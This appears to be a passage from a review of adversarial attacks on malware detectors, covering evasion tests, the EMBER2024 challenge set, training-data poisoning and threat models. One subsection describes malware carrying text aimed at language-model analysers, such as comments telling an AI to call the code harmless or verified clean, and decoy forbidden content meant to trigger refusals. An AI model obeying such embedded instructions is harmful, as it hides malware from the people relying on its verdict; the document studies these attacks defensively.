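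This shows that an attack on a research model can affect commercial products, but it does not show that the products' learned models failed. Kaspersky makes this objection to an earlier, similar test by Demetrio and colleagues. Most products still use traditional methods as well, and any change to a file may defeat some of those. MRG Effitas gives two ways this can happen. A product may recognise known malware by a fingerprint of the whole file, which changes if anyone appends a byte. Some products also seem to save time by checking simple facts, such as the number of sections, before they search for a signature.

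CUJO AI's results from 2020 support the objection. Ten original malware files from the contest had an average detection rate of 79% on VirusTotal, and the versions that won the contest had a rate of 62%. Adding sections of meaningless data lowered the rate from 79% to 65%, and putting the malware into a self-extracting archive lowered it to 53%. The archive was made with ordinary compression software and without regard to machine learning, but it lowered detection more than the winning versions, which were designed to evade learned models.

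Ceschin and colleagues looked specifically at five products whose vendors say they use machine learning. They give detailed results for two of the 50 contest files, the one whose overall detection changed least after it was altered and the one whose detection changed most. All five products detected both originals. Three missed the altered version of the first file, and four missed the altered version of the second. These products may also have components that don't use machine learning, so the test narrows down the possible causes of the misses without identifying which one was responsible.

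The same uncertainty applies when a product detects an altered file. MRG Effitas found that traditional signatures still caught most files with appended data, although such files had fooled some of the contest's models. A high detection rate may therefore be weak evidence that the learned model is robust. The Cylance test was more informative because the researchers could get the model's score separately and also run some of the files on a protected machine. Vendors can make both measurements for their own products, but outsiders usually cannot.

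## Observed files: adversarial and ordinary malware arrive together

Vendors and researchers who collect files in the wild receive adversarial and ordinary malware mixed together and unlabelled. They can see that detectors missed a file, but they have to infer why. People who test a product usually alter the files themselves, so they know which ones are adversarial.

### Malware that every scanner missed at first

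Joyce and colleagues built EMBER2024 from files that people uploaded to VirusTotal, which scans each file with about 70 antivirus products. Every day from 24 September 2023 to 14 December 2024, they listed files that were new to the site and collected the products' verdicts within 24 hours. They collected the verdicts again at least 90 days after the upload. Vendors update their products in the meantime, so a later scan can detect malware that the first one missed. If an apparently harmless file had not been rescanned 30 days or more after its upload, they requested a new scan.

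The later verdicts determined the labels. A file counts as benign if no product flagged it, and as malicious if at least five did. Those five must have no known business ties, since companies that license the same scanning engine do not give independent verdicts. The researchers discarded files that met neither condition. They then drew a fixed number of files per week for each of six formats and skipped near-duplicates, which gave them 3.2 million files. Files from the first 52 weeks form the training set, and files from the last 12 weeks form the test set.

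A "challenge" set contains 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal flagged at first, but enough products flagged at least 30 days later. These files come from all 64 weeks, and none is in the training or test set.

These rules keep the most evasive malware out of the challenge set. The dataset labels a malicious file as benign if every product still missed it at the later scan, and omits it if only three products caught it. The challenge set therefore consists of malware that products missed at first but detected later. Its size is also a poor guide to how common such malware is, because the researchers fixed the size of the main dataset in advance. PDF files make up 2% of the main dataset and 13% of the challenge set, which may mean that scanners are slower to recognise new malicious PDFs, but the weekly quotas make this comparison rough.

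### How much harder these files are

Joyce and colleagues trained decision trees on all six formats and tested them on the ordinary test set, then on the challenge files mixed with that set's benign files.

| | Ordinary test set | Challenge malware with the same benign files |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malware | 50% | 2% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.997 | 0.572 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.997 | 0.954 |

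Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and recall is another name for the detection rate. The precision-recall curve plots the two against each other as the defender moves the threshold. The area under the ROC curve, already used in the defence experiments, is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one.

Precision depends on how much malware the test contains. At a false positive rate of 1%, the trees detect 94.5% of the ordinary test malware. With 303,000 malicious and 303,000 benign files, about 99% of the files they flag are malicious. If the test had contained only 6,315 malicious files, no harder to detect than the others, the trees would have detected about 5,970 of them and still raised about 3,030 false alarms, for a precision of 66%. Some of the fall from 0.997 to 0.572 therefore comes from the smaller share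 of malware in the test and would have happened with ordinary malware too.

Another experiment by Joyce and colleagues shows roughly how large this effect is. They mixed 2,709 malicious files from 75 families absent from the training data with the same benign files. Malware made up less than 1% of that test, an even smaller share than in the challenge test, yet the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.899. Unfamiliar families are unlikely to be easier to detect than familiar ones, so the small share of malware can hardly explain more than about a quarter of the fall to 0.572, and the rest must come from the files themselves.

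The ROC area does not depend on the share of malware in a test. The chance that a benign file outranks a malicious one rose about fifteenfold, from 0.3% to 4.6%. Joyce and colleagues consider the ROC figures misleading because malware is so rare in the challenge test. They have a point, since the ROC area averages over all false positive rates, including ones far too high for a usable detector. But the precision-recall area is a poor way to compare tests with different shares of malware, as the results for single formats show. Each row gives the score of a detector trained only on that format. The malware shares are calculated from the number of files in each test.

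| Format | Share of malware in the challenge test | Precision-recall area | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, 32-bit | 1.8% | 0.665 | 0.969 |
| Windows, 64-bit | 1.3% | 0.465 | 0.950 |
| Windows, .NET | 2.6% | 0.854 | 0.987 |
| Android | 1.1% | 0.237 | 0.910 |
| Linux | 11.4% | 0.601 | 0.931 |
| PDF | 11.8% | 0.784 | 0.907 |

Joyce and colleagues single out Android apps and 64-bit Windows programs as particularly difficult. By ROC area, however, PDF files are the hardest. Their precision-recall score looks good largely because malware makes up nearly 12% of the PDF test set. The Android result is also unstable. The detector trained on all formats had a precision-recall area of 0.764 on the same apps, only 256 of which were malicious.

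### Why a missed file need not be a crafted one

The challenge files are harder to detect than ordinary malware, both for a learned detector and for the products on VirusTotal. This does not prove that anyone designed them to mislead a learned detector. A malware author may have changed a program to escape a signature without considering the learned model. Other files may have escaped detection because nobody had seen anything like them.

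An unaltered file can also escape a learned detector. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* starts from 44,607 malicious Windows programs in public collections. Before the researchers changed any of them, the 2018 EMBER classifier detected 42.1% and the EMBER2024 classifier detected 97.6%. Anyone who treated the files missed by the older classifier as adversarial would have given that label to more than half of the collection.

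Altering malware can also make it easier to detect. The researchers ran five tools that automatically alter malware and kept the best version of each file. The 2018 classifier detected the altered versions of 3,001 files that it had originally missed. Almost all of these versions came from a single tool designed to fool a different classifier. They are still adversarial by intention because they were made to evade detection.

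#### Packing

At least two of the five alteration programs can pack a file, and the result may be no different from what a software company gets with the same packing tool. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* describes tests of Gym-malware, an early program of this kind, in which packing with UPX was the most consistently effective change. Demetrio and colleagues, by contrast, found that packing malware with UPX hardly changed its scores on their detectors. The effect of packing therefore depends on the detector, and it is even harder to establish why a file was packed.

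A large drop in detections does not show that the attacker knew anything about the detectors, which is another reason not to infer intent from it. In Gym-malware's tests on one collection, a version that had learned which edits to choose reduced the median number of VirusTotal products that flagged a file from 54 to 26, out of 65. A version that chose its edits at random reduced the median to 16.

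EMBER2024 names the packer for only 99,235 malicious files, about 6% of its malware. The labels come from the names that antivirus products give to malware, which often don't mention a packer. When the researchers trained detectors to recognise 32 packers from a file's features, precision averaged only 21%. They also added 88 features that record errors and warnings from parsing a Windows program, because packed or modified programs often don't parse correctly. These features may help a detector notice that something changed a file after its developer compiled it, but they can't show why.

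*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes one such case. An installer posed as a recipe app and carried a hidden program that let attackers control the computer. The file's contents were packed or encrypted, and it had a valid digital signature from a company whose certificate has since become invalid. The signature at first kept static detection from flagging the file. Palo Alto's software marked it as suspicious because the signer was rare among the customer's computers and the contents looked almost random, and a sandbox then confirmed that it was malicious.

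Legitimate installers also have signatures and compressed contents. The attackers may have wanted the signature to mislead detectors, to reassure people who saw the company's name, or quite possibly both.

#### Drift

Concept drift, like packing, is hard to separate from deliberate evasion. The age of the older classifier's training data probably accounts for much of the gap between 42.1% and 97.6%, although the newer classifier also has more features and more training files. But some of the drift a defender measures is the result of past evasion, because attackers change malware partly to avoid detection.

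Pierazzi and colleagues used a random split in their Android experiment, which separated drift from deliberate evasion, but the experiment does not show how the two are related outside the laboratory.

The ordinary test files in EMBER2024 are up to 12 weeks newer than the training data, and the detector still separates malicious from benign files almost perfectly. Joyce and colleagues conclude that it can handle several weeks of drift. The challenge files come from all 64 weeks of the dataset, including the 52 weeks that the training files cover. Unless most of the challenge files date from the last few months, they are hard to detect because they were unusual for their time, not because they are newer than the training data. A new family, a rare programming tool or a deliberate disguise could each explain why they were unusual, but the dates aren't enough to tell which one does.

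Even several versions of the same program may not show whether an attacker was altering it to escape detection. Unit 42 found seven versions of the ransomware FunkSec that its developer had compiled within six days in January 2025. Unit 42 takes the pace as a sign that the developer wrote the program with the help of a language model, but an attacker who altered the program until it escaped detection would leave the same kind of series.

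### How the mixture gets into training data

Defenders also train on the files they collect. Security companies exchange malware under sharing agreements, and researchers use public repositories or buy commercial feeds. Adversarial files can enter all of these sources. Some come from researchers who upload altered files to VirusTotal, including some files from the 2026 adversarial dataset. A collection of newly uploaded malware may therefore include files made by researchers rather than criminals.

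An adversarial file does the most damage if it enters the training data labeled "benign". A defender who takes labels from antivirus verdicts can mislabel the file this way whenever it fools the antivirus products. This amounts to a poisoning attack, even if the attacker only wanted to evade detection.

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* simulates this contamination. The researchers trained decision trees on EMBER features, replacing between 0.1% and 20% of the training data with altered malware across experiments. They also varied how many of the altered files were mislabeled, from none to all. The mislabeled share represents how often the altered malware also fools whichever detector the defender uses to assign labels.

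With no altered files in the training data, the detector missed 26.1% of the altered malware held out for testing. When altered files made up 0.5% of the training data and were all labeled "benign", it missed 92.8%. Its F1 score on ordinary files was 0.996 in both cases, so a defender who tests only on ordinary files would not notice the problem. To notice it, the defender needs test files that are known to be adversarial, and a collection of real files does not show which ones are.

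When at most 10% of the altered files were mislabelled, the detector usually missed less altered malware than it did when trained without altered files, because training on them worked as adversarial training. When 20% or more were mislabelled, it missed more, whatever the share of altered files in the training data. On a second collection, the detector tolerated slightly more errors and still did better with 20% of the altered files mislabelled than with no altered files.

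The jump from 26.1% to 92.8% is probably larger than most defenders would see. It comes from a collection with only 17 malware families, and the detector trained on it found 27.5% of the malware in the second, more varied collection. A detector trained on that second collection already missed 72.9% of the altered files before any poisoning, so its miss rate had less room to rise. The altered files for training and testing came from the same programs, so the detector may have learned to treat traces of those programs as a sign of harmless software. Nobody checked that the altered malware still worked, and a few of the files were duplicates or unchanged.

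How often labels are wrong in practice depends on the labeling rule. Under Joyce and colleagues' rule, an altered file gets the label "benign" only if it escapes all of the roughly 70 products. Few laboratory attacks come close to that. In a test with 200 files, Demetrio and colleagues' method of adding sections from benign programs lowered the average number of detections from 46.6 to 34.5, still far above the five needed for the label "malicious". A defender who counts votes would mostly label such files correctly and end up with a more robust detector. The risk of mislabeling is much greater for one who copies the verdicts of a single older model.

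Labels also depend on when they are assigned. All 6,315 challenge files looked clean on the day of their first scan, so a detector trained on that day's labels would have learned to accept them. Waiting a month or more corrects those labels, but it delays training on new malware and still leaves malware that every product misses labelled as clean.

In a dataset the size of EMBER2024, 0.5% of the training data is about 13,000 files. To poison that much of it, an attacker would have to keep all of those files undetected by every product for at least 30 days. The files would also have to differ from one another, since Joyce and colleagues removed near-duplicates within each week. Large-scale poisoning by this route is therefore difficult, although the experiment also found some harm at 0.1%.

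### Text written for a language model

Since 2025, some malware has contained evidence of intent that anyone can read. Security companies increasingly use language models to help analyze suspicious files. Software extracts the readable text from a file and passes it, together with the analyst's question, to a model, which gives a verdict or explains what the code does. If the text contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. This is called prompt injection, and it works the same way in emails and web pages.

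*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), from Cisco's security research group Talos, traces the practice in malware. The earliest example is FRUITSHELL, a short script from January 2025 that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. A comment at the top, addressed to AI systems, describes the script as harmless and not worth analysing. It also mentions a trivial calculation that the script does not contain. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four authors. None was a version of FRUITSHELL, so their authors had apparently copied only the comment.

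Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (June 2025) described a program containing text that told the AI model analysing it to disregard its earlier instructions. The program looked like an experiment or one component of something larger, and the researchers could only speculate about why its author had included the text. The attack failed against some of the models they tried. Check Point's *AI Evasion* reports that the company's own analysis system labelled the file malicious and mentioned the attempted prompt injection, which was a further reason to distrust the file.

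#### Hades and GuardBreaker

The text has since appeared in real attacks. In June 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into packages on PyPI, the public library where programmers download Python software. StepSecurity (2026), a company that protects software development systems, calls this the Hades campaign and lists 29 affected packages. The code steals passwords and access keys and tries to spread to other packages. Its main file begins with plain-text instructions for a language model to ignore the code that follows, classify the package as verified and clean, and write a reassuring report.

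The same campaign also used text to make a model refuse to work. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) cites researchers at the security company Socket, who found forged system instructions in the packages and content on subjects that a model's safety rules forbid. A model that refuses to continue may never reach the malicious code. Such text can also confuse the model or make it reach a verdict too early if the analysis system passes on the start of a file without marking it as untrusted, according to an analysis quoted in Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026).

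ESET, an antivirus company, uses the name GuardBreaker for a similar trick in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had put a decoy request for help with building a nuclear weapon into a comment in a script. The script downloads and installs another program, which the group uses to deliver further malware. ESET infers that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system. This fits earlier attacks in which the group's malware looked for well-known analysis programs on the computer. ESET does not report that the trick worked. The trick lets the malware through if the defender's system skips files that the AI refuses to analyse, but it draws attention to the malware if the system sends every such file to a human analyst.

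ESET also mentions a package in npm, the equivalent library for JavaScript, whose author repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times. The repetitions were probably meant to use up a model's input limit before it reached the malicious script further down.

#### Free for the attacker and visible to the defender

Talos has collected 84 samples from four malware families that contain text of this kind, dating from January 2025 to July 2026. In Talos's tests, the best techniques influenced the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. This is well below the evasion rates of the stronger laboratory attacks on static detectors. But an attacker can write a sentence without gradients, queries or any access to the detector, so even a modest chance of success may be worth the effort.

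The text does not risk breaking the malware either. A computer skips comments when it runs a script, so FRUITSHELL and the GuardBreaker script do the same thing with or without them. In the formal theory's terms, the edit is safe by construction, much like bytes appended to the end of a Windows program. Attackers can also add the text easily, as a comparison by the security company Zscaler shows. Of three waves of the worm campaign that includes Hades, only the Hades wave contained text against AI scanners.

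However, the text has to be readable to affect the model, so a defender can read it too, and Fetterman concludes that it is always detectable. Unlike the bytes that fool MalConv, which mean nothing to a person, a sentence telling an AI system to report a file as clean has few innocent explanations. The sentence doesn't affect older detection methods. In SC World's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions*, the researchers who examined the text say that pattern-matching rules, measures of disorder in a file and behavioural rules "still work". They consider the trick practical only against systems that rely on a language model first and don't isolate the file's contents.

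A defender could also remove comments before the model reads a script, and the attack would then fail the condition that Pierazzi and colleagues call robustness to preprocessing. Fetterman recommends building the analysis system so that it always treats text from a file as evidence and never as an instruction. This is hard to do because, as ESET notes, current language models can't reliably separate instructions from untrusted content. The analysis system around the model has to separate them instead.

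Such text is an unusually clear sign of intent, but a file containing it may still be an experiment, as the one from Check Point perhaps was, or a security team's test of its own scanner. The number of samples also depends on how Talos looks for them. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a tool that searches information about files, such as extracted text, sandbox results and antivirus labels, without opening the files. It applies up to 24 filters, one of which looks for text addressed to AI analysis systems. The resulting collection contains only the attempts that the filters recognise, so it may miss unexpected wording and cannot show what share of all malware contains such text.

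These samples also differ from the rest of adversarial malware detection. The attacker targets a general-purpose language model and exploits its readiness to follow instructions, rather than a rule learned from labelled malware. Intent is easiest to see in these files, and neither packing nor drift is a confounder, but the attack they contain did not originate with malware and is not specific to it.

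### How many reach a real target

Public malware collections can give a false impression of what attackers are doing. Palo Alto's Unit 42 gathered 405 AI-related malware samples from VirusTotal, the company's own sandbox and published reports. Its broad definition included programs written with a language model, programs that consult one while running, and ordinary malware with an AI product's name in its filename. Only 12 of the 405 samples (3%) appeared on computers running Palo Alto's protection software between December 2024 and June 2025, excluding test accounts.

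Much of the remainder was code published to demonstrate a technique. Some of the ransomware, for example, demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can withdraw money, and other programs attacked only the computer they ran on. Research organisations had uploaded many of the files, each only once. Companies had uploaded others to test their own defences, often several times within a short period. Other files were conventional malware that used the name of an AI product to attract victims.

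This finding concerns AI-linked malware in general. Unit 42 does not say that any of the 12 files contained text aimed at a language model, so the 3% does not estimate how often such text reaches a target. The number of files also does not measure the number of victims. Seven of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, while the fake recipe app alone turned up in more than 50 organisations.

According to Unit 42, Palo Alto's products blocked all 12 files without needing a new method. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and the way the files were selected favours it. A file could enter the list of 405 only after somebody had recognised it as malware, so one that deceived everyone would be missing, as it would be from the challenge set of EMBER2024. The gap between 405 and 12 is a more reliable result. It suggests that counts from public repositories, including the 84 samples from Talos,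 include an unknown number of experiments. But Unit 42 examined customers' computers only up to June 2025, about a year before Hades.

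## Threat models: what attackers know, want and do

In a laboratory test, the attacker tries to fool one particular learned detector. Defenders outside the laboratory can rarely tell whether anyone has tried this, but they still have to decide which attacks to prepare for. Security researchers record this decision in a threat model, which describes the attacker a system should withstand. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) describes the attacker by goal, knowledge and capabilities. Knowledge is what the attacker has access to, such as the training data or the model's parameters, and capabilities are what the attacker can alter or submit.

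The survey by Li and colleagues lists three possible goals. An indiscriminate attacker wants as much malware as possible to go undetected, a targeted attacker wants particular files to get through, and an availability attacker wants to make the detector unusable, for instance by causing many false alarms. Most research assumes an indiscriminate attacker, and the evasion rate measures that attacker's success. This rate can mislead a defender who faces a targeted attacker. If each variant of a program has an independent 10% chance of evading detection, an attacker who tries 20 variants has an 88% chance that at least one gets through, although the detected variants may alert the defender.

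Experiments often change the attacker's knowledge and capability together, so their effects can't be separated. Li and colleagues' study of drift-adaptive detectors used two attacks that differed in both. The gradient attack used full knowledge of the model and could change every pixel, while MalGuise used no inside knowledge and had to produce a valid Windows file. The gap between their success rates therefore doesn't show how much the knowledge helped.

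### Between white-box and black-box

Li and colleagues' survey replaces the two labels with five numbers, one for each thing the defender controls and the attacker may partly know.

| Under the defender's control | Measure of what the attacker has |
|---|---|
| Training set | a₁: the share of the training files that the attacker also holds |
| Defence technique | a₂: 1 if the attacker knows it, otherwise 0 |
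| Feature set | a₃: the share of the features that the attacker knows |
| Learning algorithm, including parameters and settings | a₄: from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything) |
| Response to queries | a₅: 1 if the attacker can query without limit, 0 if there is a limit |

A white-box attacker is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and a black-box attacker is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Every other combination is a grey-box attacker. The scheme gives only a partial order, so it cannot rank every pair of attackers. For example, someone who knows all the features but has no training files is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), and someone who holds 30% of the training files but doesn't know the features is (0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0). Neither is stronger than the other, so a detector that withstands one may still fail against the other.

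An attacker who is at least as high as another on all five numbers, and can make the same edits, can do anything the other can. This applies to the best possible attack, but real attacks may use their knowledge badly. For example, *Adversarial EXEmples* tested attacks that add bytes in front of a program's first section. The gradient gave a white-box attack on MalConv almost no guidance, while a black-box search succeeded.

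Several attacks on or near real products lie between the two end points. The table omits the defence technique, which matters little in these cases.

| Attacker | Training files | Features | Learned model | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skylight's researchers, against Cylance | none | all, with the strings scrambled | all | unlimited |
| Kaspersky's attacker with limited knowledge | none | all | none | enough to train substitutes |
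| The black-box agent in *REPLICANT* | none assumed | none assumed | none | 20 verdicts per app |

The first two attackers differ only in whether they have the model, which made little difference to the success rate in Kaspersky's experiment. The survey likewise concludes that knowing the features is critical for transferring attacks from a substitute model to the real one. It recommends keeping the feature set secret, for example by choosing it at random.

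Knowledge can also save an attacker work without making any new edit possible. In their experiments with transplanted code, Herzog and colleagues removed pieces whose features duplicated those of another piece. This left 7,694 pieces for attacking MalSets and 3,143 for attacking detectors with a fixed list of features. An attacker who doesn't know the features cannot tell which pieces are duplicates. An attacker with full knowledge of MalSets can also work out that most pieces, 5,138 in the median case, would leave the score unchanged, while one who can only submit finished apps would waste queries on them.

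The numbers in the survey's scheme measure an attacker's knowledge only roughly. Ten features that account for most of the detector's decision help an attacker more than a thousand that it hardly uses, but a₃ counts them all equally. A bigger problem is that a₁ counts only files that both the attacker and the defender have. An attacker who collects different malware from the same sources scores zero on a₁ but may still train a very good substitute.

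Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, classify attackers by whether their data come from the same source as the defender's, whether they use the same type of model, and whether their training set has the same balance between classes. This gives eight cases, and the white-box attacker is in the one where all three match. The researchers tested this on pictures, such as cats and dogs, collected separately through Google and Bing. In about 13,000 tests, a mismatch in any of the three noticeably reduced the success of transferred attacks. They also point out that attackers outside the white-box case do not know which of the eight cases they are in. Nothing in the argument is specific to pictures, and class balance could matter a good deal for malware, because researchers often train on equal numbers of malicious and benign files while a company may not.

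Papers use "white-box" and "black-box" to mean different things. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) collects definitions from earlier work. Co and colleagues' white-box attacker has the model and its training data. Shan and colleagues' white-box attacker has the model but not the data, and Hui and colleagues call almost the same attacker "gray-box". A black-box attacker may have no substitute data or, in a paper by Suya and colleagues, ready-trained models for the same task. Two "black-box" evasion rates may therefore involve very different attackers.

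### What the defender knows about the attacker

The survey describes the defender's knowledge of the attacker in the same way. The attacker controls four things that the defender may partly know: the manipulation set, the tactic (evasion or poisoning, with their variants), the technique used to find the changes, and the adversarial files themselves. A defender who knows all four is represented as (1, 1, 1, 1), and one who has only a few captured samples is close to (0, 0, 0, 0).

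The number for the manipulation set is the share of the attacker's possible edits that the defender knows. This share can overstate the protection. *REPLICANT* hardened detectors with half of the pieces of benign code, a value of about 0.5, but this gave much less than half of the protection because the attacker could choose from the other half.

Adversarial training requires the most knowledge of the attacker, because the defender has to produce the attacks in advance. A monotonic detector requires less, because its designer has to know which features an attacker can lower but not which benign content the attacker will add.

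### How much adversarial malware justifies a hardened detector

A threat model also has to say how common the attacks are, because a hardened detector usually catches less ordinary malware. Suppose detector A catches 95% of ordinary malware and 10% of adversarial malware, and a hardened detector B catches 91% and 60%. All the numbers in this example are invented. If a share q of the malware is adversarial, the overall detection rates are:

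- A: 0.95(1 − q) + 0.10q = 0.95 − 0.85q
- B: 0.91(1 − q) + 0.60q = 0.91 − 0.31q

B catches more when 0.54q is greater than 0.04, so q has to exceed 4/54, or about 7.4%.

| Adversarial share of the malware | A catches | B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| 1% | 94.2% | 90.7% |
| 7.4% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| 20% | 78.0% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 75.5% |

An experiment that attacks every malicious file corresponds to q = 100%, where B is six times as good as A. A test on an ordinary collection is close to q = 0, where A is better. Both tests can be correct, but neither is enough for the defender to choose a detector.

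The break-even point changes if some misses do more damage than others. Attackers who put effort into disguising a program may be after something valuable. If missing an adversarial file does ten times as much damage as missing an ordinary one, B is the better choice once 0.8% of the malware is adversarial.

#### Attackers respond to the choice

The defender cannot treat q as fixed, because q depends on the detector. Disguising a file raises its chance of getting past A from 5% to 90%, a gain of 85 percentage points, and its chance of getting past B from 9% to 40%, a gain of 31 points. If the disguise costs an attacker half of what a successful infection is worth, it is profitable against A but not against B. If all attackers reason this way, A receives only adversarial malware and catches 10% of it, while B receives only ordinary malware and catches 91% of it.

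A defender who uses B would then see no adversarial files and might conclude that hardening was a waste, but adversarial files would reappear if the defender switched to A. So a lack of attacks on a hardened product is poor evidence that it didn't need hardening.

The result depends on the cost of the disguise. If it costs a fifth of the value of an infection, attackers disguise their files against both detectors, and B catches 60% while A catches 10%. If it costs nine tenths, no attacker uses a disguise, and A is slightly better. The example also assumes that attackers know which detector they face and all have the same costs. In reality, some malware authors sell to many customers and can spread the cost of a disguise across them, while others use a program once.

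#### False alarms

The comparison also depends on how many benign files each detector flags. Suppose 10,000 of a million files are malicious, and the false positive rate is 0.1% for A and 1% for B. A then raises 990 false alarms and B raises 9,900. If 20% of the malware is adversarial, B catches 680 more malicious files than A but raises 8,910 more false alarms, about 13 for each additional detection. Few companies would accept that many.

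A defender might prefer to keep A and add a filter that picks out adversarial files for closer inspection. The survey calls this sanitizing examples and finds it effective against black-box and grey-box attacks, but not against white-box ones. If adversarial files are rare, most of the filter's alarms can also be false. For example, if 100 of the million files are adversarial, and the filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest, it raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one in a hundred alarms is then correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 non-adversarial files.

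Filtering out adversarial files is much harder than it appears in papers that test filters on equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary files. A filter for text addressed to an AI system may be an exception, because hardly any benign files contain such text.

### Looking for gradients in real attacks

Apruzzese and colleagues come from universities and from companies such as Meta and Norton. Their paper grew out of a research seminar in July 2022, where participants from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess". They conclude in the abstract that attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning, so security staff have not made defences against adversarial examples a priority.

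To check this, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm caused by AI systems. They found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. This is weak evidence, since the database depends on people noticing and reporting incidents, and victims may not notice a successful evasion.

They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, so human experts had to judge them. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

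This is better evidence because the system was in daily use. However, the 9,000 pages in the sample all scored near the boundary between the two verdicts. The sample therefore excludes pages that the detector confidently accepted, and a good attack would produce such pages because it pushes the score well past the boundary. The study shows more clearly what makes a detector uncertain than what leads it to the wrong verdict.

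Facebook's spam detection has four layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. An attacker has to get past all four, whereas most experiments include only one. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries. Facebook uses deep learning mainly in the last layer, which few events reach. The response also comes after a delay, so an attacker may not learn which action triggered it.

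The other case is the phishing track of the 2021 evasion competition. The winning team used 320 queries, the usual measure of an attacker's effort, and the third-placed team used 608. But the winners were the last of the leading teams to submit, and the third-placed team was the first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an optimisation method. Working time can evidently be a greater burden on an attacker than queries. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human work.

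The poster by Apruzzese and colleagues quotes Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the antivirus company Sophos, on malware. He thinks the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces many different attacks without a recognisable pattern, rather than optimising an adversarial example. This view was reasonable in 2022, but language models have since made programming cheaper, so the cost may deter fewer attackers now.

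The researchers answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)", and they call for forensic methods that could recognise such attacks. Someone who finds a file with unusual bytes at the end usually cannot tell whether they were chosen using a gradient, by random search or by hand.

#### The same finding repeated

Later papers often cite this work as if it settled the question. In network intrusion detection, where a model looks for attacks in traffic, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites the same failure to find an attacker who used gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also relies on work by Apruzzese and colleagues to show that evidence of such attackers is lacking. It adds that outsiders have neither the model's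 gradients nor an easy way to query it, and that resource-intensive defences bring little benefit in that field.

Those reasons are sound for network traffic, but they apply only partly to malware. A company's intrusion detector runs inside its own network, but an attacker can buy an antivirus product, or download a free one, and test files against it at home.

Whether an attacker uses a gradient also matters less than the title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper suggests. Nasr and colleagues reply that someone attacking Gmail's file-type classifier could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping whichever works best. The gradient reduces the number of trials by identifying promising bytes. Skylight attacked Cylance without gradients, as Demetrio and colleagues did with the EMBER trees. Preparing only for gradient attacks is a mistake, but the lack of gradients in real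 attacks doesn't make learned detectors safe.

### How much access outsiders have

Grosse and colleagues asked whether real systems give outsiders the access that published attacks assume. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who work with AI filled in their questionnaire, though 70 of them only in part. About 14% worked for cybersecurity companies.

White-box evasion requires access to the model and a way to submit inputs. Only 4.1% of the respondents, about 11 people, said that outsiders had both. The share rose to 34.6% when access to the model was not required. These figures show where an attack would be possible in principle, but not that it would succeed.

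In their survey, Grosse and colleagues also compared how many queries systems allow with how many black-box attacks need. Of 11 published attacks, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents set their limit in that range, while 36.5% allowed no queries, 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, and 15.6% allowed any number. They conclude that researchers concentrate on a case that is rare in practice.

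The mismatch is real but much smaller than the 4.8% suggests, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows more. Counting those systems too, between 24% and 29% of respondents would let an outsider make the roughly 500 queries per file that Demetrio and colleagues used. Up to 44% would allow the queries made by the agent in *REPLICANT*, which needs at most 20 verdicts.

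Antivirus products probably differ from the average system in this survey. Grosse and colleagues mention malware detection as a field in which companies keep their features secret, which limits the attacker. The survey asked about this secrecy, but the answers were too uninformative to use. But a product that runs on the customer's computer has no effective query limit. The survey responses also cover only the access that companies intend to give, not leaks or theft, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the actual threat may be greater.

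#### What practitioners worry about

In an earlier survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners about attacks they had experienced. Some reported evasion or poisoning, so such attacks occur outside the laboratory. The practitioners seemed more worried about ordinary security problems, such as stolen access or botnets. Those who considered an attack irrelevant often said that the way they used their model made it infeasible.

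The low priority that companies give to these attacks is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because fewer than a third of the respondents said they knew anything about adversarial machine learning, and those who did were more concerned about individual attacks. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) found a similar link between security training and concern, but they surveyed only 12 professionals.

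### Managing the risk without a robust model

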